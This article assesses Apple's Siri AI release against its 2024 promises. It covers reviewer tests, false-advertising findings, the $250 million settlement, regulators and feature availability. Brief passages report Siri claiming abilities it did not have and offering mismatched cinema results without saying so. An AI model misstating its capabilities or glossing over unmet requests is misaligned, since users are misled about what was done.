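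Siri AI was slower to open podfeet's garage door. Previously, podfeet gave the command one house away from home, and the door started to open within a few seconds. With Siri AI, the command took 5 to 10 seconds to reach Apple's home control system, and Siri missed it unless podfeet kept holding down the watch's button for a second after speaking. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, also complained that pausing audio took several seconds, though he thought the new version was really capable overall. For these short commands, some users now wait longer than they did with the older, more limited Siri.

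Federico Viticci of MacStories found inconsistency to be the biggest problem in the July beta, according to the round-up *Siri AI Beta* (2026). A spoken question might produce a vague error message, then work when he typed it a few seconds later. Siri also claimed abilities it didn't have. He wrote that both the search index and the actions were unreliable, even in Apple's own apps.

Apple has fixed at least one of the reported faults. When podfeet selected an old conversation in the Siri app on a Mac, windows from unrelated apps sometimes opened. podfeet reported this to Apple, and it stopped with macOS 27.2. Some of the errors from June and July may also have been fixed, but nobody seems to have asked Siri about the 49 computers again.

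### Answering from the web and from pictures

Siri mostly handled general questions well. Tom's Guide's reviewer asked it to compare an electric Audi's efficiency results, from a review on the site, with a Lucid's, and found every figure correct. Cult of Mac's reviewer had spent several minutes searching Google for a podcast episode with a lot of numbers in its title, which Siri identified immediately.

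Siri had more trouble with information that changes. The same reviewer asked where the singer Alice Merton was playing. Siri said she had no upcoming dates in the United States and her last performances had been in Europe in March, but her website listed a festival in Germany the following week. ChatGPT got this wrong too. In *Siri AI Beta*, John Voorhees of MacStories estimated that the beta's information about the world was two to three weeks out of date in places.

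Siri can also give a correct but useless answer. Pogue asked for the closest food of any kind between two conference sessions. Siri sent him to a place about 450 feet away, but when he got there, he found that it was a vending machine inside a locked federal building.

Heer asked for a cinema showing a particular film in 3D IMAX. Siri offered one showing it in ordinary 3D and another in 2D IMAX, without saying that neither fully matched his request. He considered this mostly fine, but someone in a hurry could have bought the wrong ticket.

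Siri correctly named the actor Tania Raymonde when Gizmodo's reviewer photographed a television clip on a laptop. It did worse when Cult of Mac's reviewer tried a version of the keynote's rock arch question with a picture of a sports arena in Athens, Ohio. Siri identified the arena as an art museum in Athens, Georgia, which is also a brick building. Cult of Mac's reviewer thought Siri's claims were easy to verify because it cites its sources, but Gizmodo's reviewer noticed that some of the websites it used were not reputable.

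### How often Siri AI succeeds

Apple hasn't published a success rate for Siri AI. In March 2025, it estimated internally that the delayed features worked at most two-thirds to 80% of the time, but none of these tests is directly comparable with that estimate.

Pogue's test of 125 requests is the closest comparison. Snell (2026) wrote in *David Pogue tests Siri AI* that the results included some surprising successes and "a few failures". A success rate of 80% would mean 25 failures, which is more than most people would call a few. So the released version probably did better on these requests than the 2025 software did on Apple's requests.

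But Pogue chose the requests himself after using the beta all summer, and by then he had presumably learned what Siri was good at. Apple's testers may have been looking for requests that failed.

His one-day log describes 14 requests, of which 12 (86%) worked. The exceptions were the Tim Cook photo and the vending machine. With so few requests, his true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 98%, even if these were a random sample of his requests. They weren't, because he picked a hectic day to show what Siri could do.

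The other reviews are even less suitable for estimating Siri's success rate. Reviewers write about their most interesting requests, which tend to be impressive successes and embarrassing failures. Each reviewer also used only one person's data. Siri might work much better for someone with neatly labelled photos and a single email account than for someone with several contacts who share a first name.

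Hardly any testers repeated a request, although Heer tried the restaurant booking several times. Viticci and podfeet noticed that similar requests worked one time and failed another. If results vary like this, a single success shows that Siri can handle a request, but not that it usually will.

A better test would use a phone filled with invented messages, emails and photos, so the tester would know the right answers and other people could repeat the test. The tester would write all the requests before trying any. With 100 requests, an 80% success rate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from a 95% success rate.

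### The 2024 requests tried on Siri AI

Reviewers mostly tried their own questions, and few set out to repeat Apple's 2024 requests. The table lists the closest test in these reviews for each of those requests.

| 2024 request | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "When is my mom's flight landing?" | The reviewers' own flights (Gizmodo, Pogue) | Worked, but with no evidence of live tracking |
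| The lunch plan in a text | A breakfast plan in a group chat (Cult of Mac) | Worked |
| The drive from the airport to "there" | A drive with a stop in a town he named (Pogue) | Worked |
| Jamie's podcast | An episode with numbers in its title (Cult of Mac) | Found, with links, but nobody had recommended it in a message |
| A friend's book recommendations | A girlfriend's taste in food (Gizmodo) | Worked |
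| A licence number typed into a form | A hotel membership number (Pogue) | Siri gave the number, with no form to fill in |
| A moved meeting and a daughter's play | None | Untested |
| "Add this address to his contact card" | Calendar events from open emails (Tom's Guide) | Worked, but did not involve a contact |
| The cicada article from the Reading List | None | Untested |
| Barbecue photos sent to Malia | "Send this to Nicki" (Pogue) | Worked for one photo already on the screen |
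| Stacey's photo found, enhanced and added to a note | Rotating a photo (Gizmodo); basic photo edits in the Siri app (Tom's Guide) | Failed in the betas |
| Files that a colleague shared | An email about a festival registration (Pogue) | Found the email, but did not involve a file |
| A Pro Camera video; a Superhuman draft | Messages sent through Telegram (podfeet) | Usually worked |

The flight question deserves a proper test because it was Apple's best-known example. Gizmodo's reviewer asked for the details of an upcoming flight to London and got the departure and arrival times from Mail. Pogue asked his watch when his flight was while he was packing, and Siri gave the flight number and an 11:15 departure. These answers are useful, but both could have come from a booking. Kelsey, however, asked about someone else's flight and needed the actual landing time. To test that, a reviewer would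 have to ask about a relative's flight while it was running late.

Pogue mentions "What's my driver's license number?" as one of his 125 requests, but his log doesn't include the answer. Reading out the number would be only half of the 2024 example, since Siri was also supposed to enter it in a form.

None of these reviewers tried the full barbecue request either, which would have Siri select several photos by event and date and send them to a friend in a single request. Siri found Pogue's photos by place and sent a photo to his wife, but in separate requests on different occasions.

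The photo editing example has the worst results so far. Kelsey had asked Siri to make a picture "pop", which involves adjusting its colours and light. The beta couldn't even rotate a picture, which is simpler. Apple may have fixed this before September.

None of the reviewers tried Federighi's question about his daughter's play. Across these tests, Siri handled most of the kinds of information that question needs, though not a traffic forecast. The Father's Day email shows that Siri can still lose part of a request when it has to combine several pieces of information.

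### Reviewers' verdicts

Many reviewers concluded that Apple had finally delivered. Christoffel (2026) said so in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, after a month with the beta. Wirth (2026), in *We Tried The New Siri Beta*, was more cautious, finding that Siri was catching up with what Apple had promised in 2024. Snell wrote in September that Siri AI "really works", though it wasn't perfect. He mainly struggled to remember to use it, because he had learned not to use the old Siri.

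Others thought Siri AI worked but came too late to be exciting. RedShark News' *Siri AI reaction* called it two years late and not groundbreaking, but possibly good enough. Thurrott's *What If Siri … Just Worked?* called the 2024 announcements "vaporware and lies", but said the new version could be the first truly useful Siri since the original.

Siri AI fared worse when reviewers compared it with rivals. Tom's Guide's reviewer, who had used Gemini for more than a year, found Siri AI nowhere near as capable or versatile. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, couldn't imagine Siri replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions. He still called it a breath of fresh air because it is built into the phone, can use personal context, and works with the apps people already have.

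These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the reviewers wanted different things. Pogue wanted to look things up without opening apps, which Siri AI does very well. Viticci spent his first weeks trying to replace Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with Siri AI, and later decided that was the wrong approach. Someone who has never used an agent would probably be more impressed by Siri AI finding a hotel number in two seconds than by anything Codex does.

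Even people who liked Siri AI criticized its ability to take actions. Snell thought the failures in Pogue's tests showed where Apple needed to improve, especially in connecting Siri to more apps, including Apple's own Health app. Benjamin Mayo, in *The New Siri AI*, called Siri "reliably intelligent" and good enough to replace his everyday use of other chatbots. But he pointed out, in a passage quoted in *Siri AI Beta*, that Siri can't operate the screen itself. If no app offers the action he wants, Siri can only tell him the steps, while Claude and Codex on a Mac will move the mouse and keep going until the job is done.

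## Advertising, lawsuits and who can use the features

The features that worked in those tests came two years late for people who bought an iPhone in autumn 2024 because of the new Siri. Apple had no Apple Intelligence features ready when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September, but it built much of the phone's advertising around them, especially Siri.

The best record of that advertising is the National Advertising Division's *Final Decision* (2025). The division is part of the US advertising industry's own system for checking claims, not a court or a government agency. It opened this inquiry on its own initiative and can recommend changes.

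### The iPhone 16 advertisements

Apple put the words "Available Now" at the top of its Apple Intelligence web page. Further down, it described onscreen awareness, personal context and app actions in the present tense. Its examples included "Send the email I drafted to April and Lilly" and Kelsey's request from the keynote for Siri to make a photo pop and then put it in a note. Only people who followed a footnote to the bottom of the page learned that some features would come "in software updates in the coming months".

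Apple also ran commercials with the actor Bella Ramsey on television and social media. Customers who later sued Apple argued that these commercials made the new Siri seem "real, available, and revolutionary", according to AARP's *How to Claim Up to $95 From Apple’s $250 Million Settlement*.

The advertisements had been running for several months when Apple announced the delay in March 2025. Apple then withdrew a commercial called "More Personal Siri". Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* reported that month that the company had taken the video off YouTube. Apple told the National Advertising Division that it would permanently drop the commercial's claims.

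Apple also added a sentence in bold to the web page under each of the three Siri descriptions: "This feature is in development and will be available with a future software update." According to heise online's *After report by consumer advocates*, it deleted the claim that the features were available now.

The division closed its case on 10 April 2025. It found that people could reasonably have taken the original page to mean that the new Siri came with the iPhone 16, and it accepted the revised page as clear enough. Its formal finding of unsupported claims concerned other features (Priority Notifications, the image tools and the ChatGPT link), which Apple had released between December 2024 and March 2025. It didn't judge the Siri commercial because Apple had already agreed to drop it.

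Apple argued that it had informed customers through the footnote, its press releases and a support page. The division answered that none of these was prominent or close to the claims, and that they contradicted the headline. Apple disagreed with the findings about features that had since come out, but it did not dispute the part about Siri and said it would follow the recommendations.

Apple probably wrote the footnote in good faith, since it expected at the time to release the Siri features within months. But people who see an "Available Now" headline have little reason to read the footnote.

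### The customers' lawsuit

On 19 March 2025, twelve days after Apple confirmed the delay, a customer, Peter Landsheft, sued the company in federal court in California. The court later combined his case with seven similar ones. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* lists claims including false advertising, unfair competition, fraud and breach of contract. The customers later added claims under the consumer laws of 37 other states. Quartz (2026) reported their argument that they would have paid less for their phones, or not bought them, if they had known the features were missing.

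The plaintiffs also told the court that the advertised features would not exist "for two or more years, if ever". Apple released Siri AI somewhat sooner than that, less than 18 months after the first lawsuit.

Apple asked the court to dismiss the case in September 2025, arguing in part that the customers hadn't properly claimed to have relied on any misleading statement. Showing reliance is difficult for such a large group, which may include people who bought an iPhone 16 for its camera and never saw a Siri advertisement. They would struggle to show that the advertising had cost them anything.

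After three sessions with a mediator, the two sides signed the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) on 5 May 2026. Apple agreed to pay $250 million, which also covers lawyers' fees and the cost of handling claims.

The settlement covers US residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model, including the 16e, in the United States between 10 June 2024, the day of the keynote, and 29 March 2025. Claimants have to confirm that they expected a new Siri feature and didn't receive it, but they don't have to swear to this under penalty of perjury.

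The standard payment is $25 per phone. It can rise to as much as $95 if few people claim, or fall below $25 if too many do. Apple can't get any unclaimed money back.

The Next Web put the number of eligible owners at about 36 million. The agreement didn't specify the lawyers' fee, but *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the writer Manton Reece, who thought 25% was typical. That would be $62.5 million. Apple also had to pay about $5.4 million up front, presumably for notices and administration, which would leave roughly $182 million for customers. The table is based on one phone per owner.

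| Share of eligible phones claimed | Number of phones | Payment per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 million | $95 (the maximum) |
| 8% | 2.9 million | About $63 |
| 20% | 7.2 million | About $25 |
| 100% | 36 million | About $5 |

In November 2026, the lawyers told the court that claimants would probably get at least $61 per phone, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026). If the other figures are about right, they expected claims for no more than 3 million phones, less than 10% of those eligible.

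Ryan Clarkson, one of the customers' lawyers, called the fund the largest advertising settlement in history. Tsai thought $25 was little consolation for someone who had paid over $800 for a phone because of features that never shipped, but he couldn't think of a good alternative. He wrote that a longer return period wouldn't help much because most people no longer have their old phone.

The judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026. Five of the named customers had objected that it treated claims of very different value alike. The judge disagreed, because the new Siri features had the same value on every eligible phone (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

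People can submit claims until 21 December 2026. The judge moved the final hearing from 29 September 2027 to 24 February 2027, as PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected* reported. Payments to customers can't begin until the judge gives final approval and the time for appeals has passed.

### What the settlement establishes

The settlement doesn't establish that Apple broke the law. Apple denied all wrongdoing, and the judge wrote that preliminary approval was not a decision on the merits. If the judge gives final approval, eligible buyers who haven't opted out will lose the right to sue Apple over the same claims, even if they never asked for the money.

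It also does little to settle whether the 2024 demonstration was real. The two sides agreed to a statement that their exchange of evidence had confirmed "the existence, development, and marketing" of the features. That counts against the theory that Apple had invented them entirely. But the lawyers negotiated the wording, and it doesn't cover how well the features worked in June 2024.

In a statement that AARP published in full, Apple said it had introduced dozens of Apple Intelligence features and had settled claims about "the availability of two additional features" so that it could concentrate on its products. It may have meant personal context and app actions, both of which it had described as unfinished in March 2025. The statement is accurate as a count, but it makes the gap sound smaller than it was. Axios pointed out that the delayed features had caused the most excitement, while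 custom emoji and writing help were merely nice to have.

### Investors and the Korean regulator

Apple still faces a separate lawsuit from its shareholders. According to Cult of Mac's *Apple settlement will pay out $250 million over delayed Siri AI*, South Korea's National Pension Service leads the lawsuit and argues that the AI delays caused billions in stock market losses. In May 2026, Apple was asking the court to dismiss the case.

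This case depends more on what Apple's executives believed, because investors in a US securities fraud case generally have to show that a company misled them knowingly or recklessly. If the executives sincerely believed a badly mistaken schedule, that would be a good defence, though it wouldn't make a phone advertisement any more accurate.

The South Korean government is also pursuing Apple over its AI advertising. After the consumer group Seoul YMCA complained in March 2025, the Korea Fair Trade Commission examined nine AI features that Apple had promoted on its iPhone 16 website. *Irreführende KI-Werbung beim iPhone 16* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) reported that investigators found four of them late or missing: Genmoji, Image Playground, Siri's step-by-step help and its use of personal context.

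On 26 November 2026, the commission announced that its investigators had recommended corrective measures and a fine. The fine could reach 67 billion won (about $50 million), according to *Apple Korea faces potential $50 mil. fine over 'deceptive' iPhone AI ads* (Lee, 2026). That maximum is 2% of the 3.35 trillion won in sales that the investigators linked to the advertising.

The longest delay was for personal context, which Apple released in Korean in October 2026, about 18 months after the early April 2025 date the investigators measured from. InternetUA's *Apple обіцяла революцію в iPhone 16, але тепер компанії загрожує великий штраф* (2026) traces the April date to a February 2025 announcement about Korean language support. Apple could therefore argue that it had promised Apple Intelligence in Korean by April, not every feature. But a Korean customer who had seen personal context on the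 iPhone 16 page would reasonably have expected it to be included.

KMUG's *공정위, 아이폰 16 ‘애플 인텔리전스’ 광고 심의 착수* (2026) noted that Apple disagrees with the investigators and that the commission has not yet decided on any penalty. Apple has six weeks from receiving the report to respond in writing. Unlike the American settlement, a decision against Apple would be an official finding that it broke advertising law. The settlement pays people who bought the phones, but a fine would not.

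### Which devices can run Siri AI

Siri AI runs on every phone model that could run the first Apple Intelligence features, so owners who waited for it don't need a newer phone. The middle column below comes from the small print on Apple's web page in early 2025, and the last comes mostly from the June 2026 press release.

| Product | First Apple Intelligence features | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max and all iPhone 16 models | The same models and later ones |
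| iPad | iPad mini (A17 Pro) and iPads with an M1 chip or later | The same |
| Mac | M1 or later | The same |
| Vision Pro | Not listed | Supported |
| Apple Watch | Not listed | Series 10 or later, Ultra 2 or later, and SE 3, with a compatible iPhone nearby |
| Apple TV | Not listed | Apple TV 4K, with second- and third-generation models added in November 2026 |

A smaller group of devices can run AFM 3 Core Advanced, the 20-billion-parameter model. Apple listed the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max, iPads with an M4 chip or later, Macs with an M3 or later, and the M5 Vision Pro. The iPads and Macs also need at least 12 GB of memory, so an M3 Mac with 8 GB can run Siri AI but not this model. At its September event, Apple promoted the same features with the new iPhone 18 Pro.

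The larger model's main benefits are more expressive voices and better dictation, which Apple hadn't promised in the 2024 preview. Personal context, onscreen awareness and app actions don't require the larger model.

Americans who bought an iPhone 15 Pro or iPhone 16 in 2024 can now use all three abilities Apple advertised, but they had to wait for iOS 27. Anyone who sold or replaced their phone before then never got those abilities on it.

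It is less clear how well these abilities work on the older phones, because the Tom's Guide and Gizmodo reviewers used phones that can run the larger model. An iPhone 15 Pro can't, so it probably sends more requests to a server. Those answers may be just as good, but the phone needs an internet connection to get them. A side-by-side test of an older and a newer phone would be useful, especially for the people Apple was advertising to in 2024.

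App support is also limited. PhoneArena reported from the September event that Siri can complete tasks in more than 300,000 apps, including WhatsApp. That same month, the New York Times found that Siri AI couldn't search WhatsApp messages. Both reports can be true if Apple counts apps that support even one action, but customers could easily expect more from such a large number.

### Usage limits, languages and the beta

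Siri AI is free, but some features have usage limits because they rely on Apple's servers. Apple said in September that most plans for iCloud+, its paid storage service, would include more use. In November it began testing this system of limits in the beta of iOS 27.3. MacRumors reported that each device gets a free daily allowance for Siri AI and other server-based features, and that people who need more can pay for an upgrade.

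This is in slight tension with the lawsuit settlement, in which Apple wrote that it expected to deliver more Siri features "at no additional cost". Berg (2026) reported in *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI* that the customers' lawyers had presented free future updates to the judge as a benefit of the deal. A free allowance arguably satisfies Apple's wording if it is large enough for ordinary use. But if older phones do send more requests to servers, their owners, many of whom are the customers who sued, could reach the limit sooner.

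Siri AI worked only in English until October, when Apple began adding other languages. Apple had planned to add five that month. Apple Intelligence as a whole supports 16 languages, including German, Italian and Turkish, which were not among those five.

The beta label is a warning to expect mistakes, and the inconsistent results in the autumn tests suggest it was fair. iDrop News expected Apple to keep the label until it thought the assistant was ready (*When Will iOS 27’s New Siri AI Features Arrive?*, 2026).

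Developers who installed the first beta in June also had to join a waiting list by tapping "Try New Siri" in Settings, and they kept the old Siri until Apple let them in. Thurrott's reviewer got in immediately, but the iDrop News writer was still waiting the next day. iDrop News expected a similar list for the public release. It is unclear whether new users still had to wait in December.

### The European Union and China

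In the EU, people can use Siri AI on a Mac, Apple Watch or Vision Pro if they choose a supported language. Apple left it out of iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 there, so an iPhone 16 owner in Paris didn't get the new Siri in September, although someone with a six-year-old M1 Mac could use it.

Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to give competitors access to some of their features. The law's operating system rules cover the iPhone and iPad but not Apple's other products, which explains the split between devices.

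Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* that it had spent several months proposing ways to launch Siri AI while "safely supporting other virtual assistants", and that regulators had accepted none of them. It presents this as a privacy and security problem. The concern is understandable, because a rival assistant with the same access as Siri AI could read people's messages and act in their apps, and Apple couldn't control what the rival did with the data.

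The European Commission replied that leaving out Siri AI was Apple's own decision, according to TechNews' *DMA 法害 Siri AI 無法在歐盟推出？* (2026). The Commission later published a question-and-answer page on the dispute. In August, *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) found that the page's account was quite different from Apple's claim that the law prevented the launch.

Both sides' accounts can be true. The law sets conditions for offering Siri AI but doesn't ban it, and Apple decided not to launch under those conditions. Apple's phrase "due to DMA" leaves out that decision, and the Commission's reply leaves out how burdensome complying might be. It is harder to tell whether Apple could give competitors enough access without putting people's data at risk, which depends on the details of the proposals that the regulators rejected.

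Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the dispute with the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, in a video call on 30 June. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks were constructive but that Siri AI remained blocked on European iPhones. Apple had delayed Apple Intelligence in Europe once before, but this time it gave no timeline, according to *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026).

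Europeans with both an iPhone and a Mac can use Siri AI on the Mac to search any messages, email and photos that sync to it. They can look up a hotel confirmation number at their desk, but they can't ask their iPhone about their mom's flight on the way to the airport.

Apple isn't offering Siri AI on any device in China while it works through the country's regulatory requirements. The other new Apple Intelligence features are unavailable there too, and in September PhoneArena noted that Apple's small print still excluded the country. iDrop News thought the Chinese process might be less contentious than the dispute with the EU.
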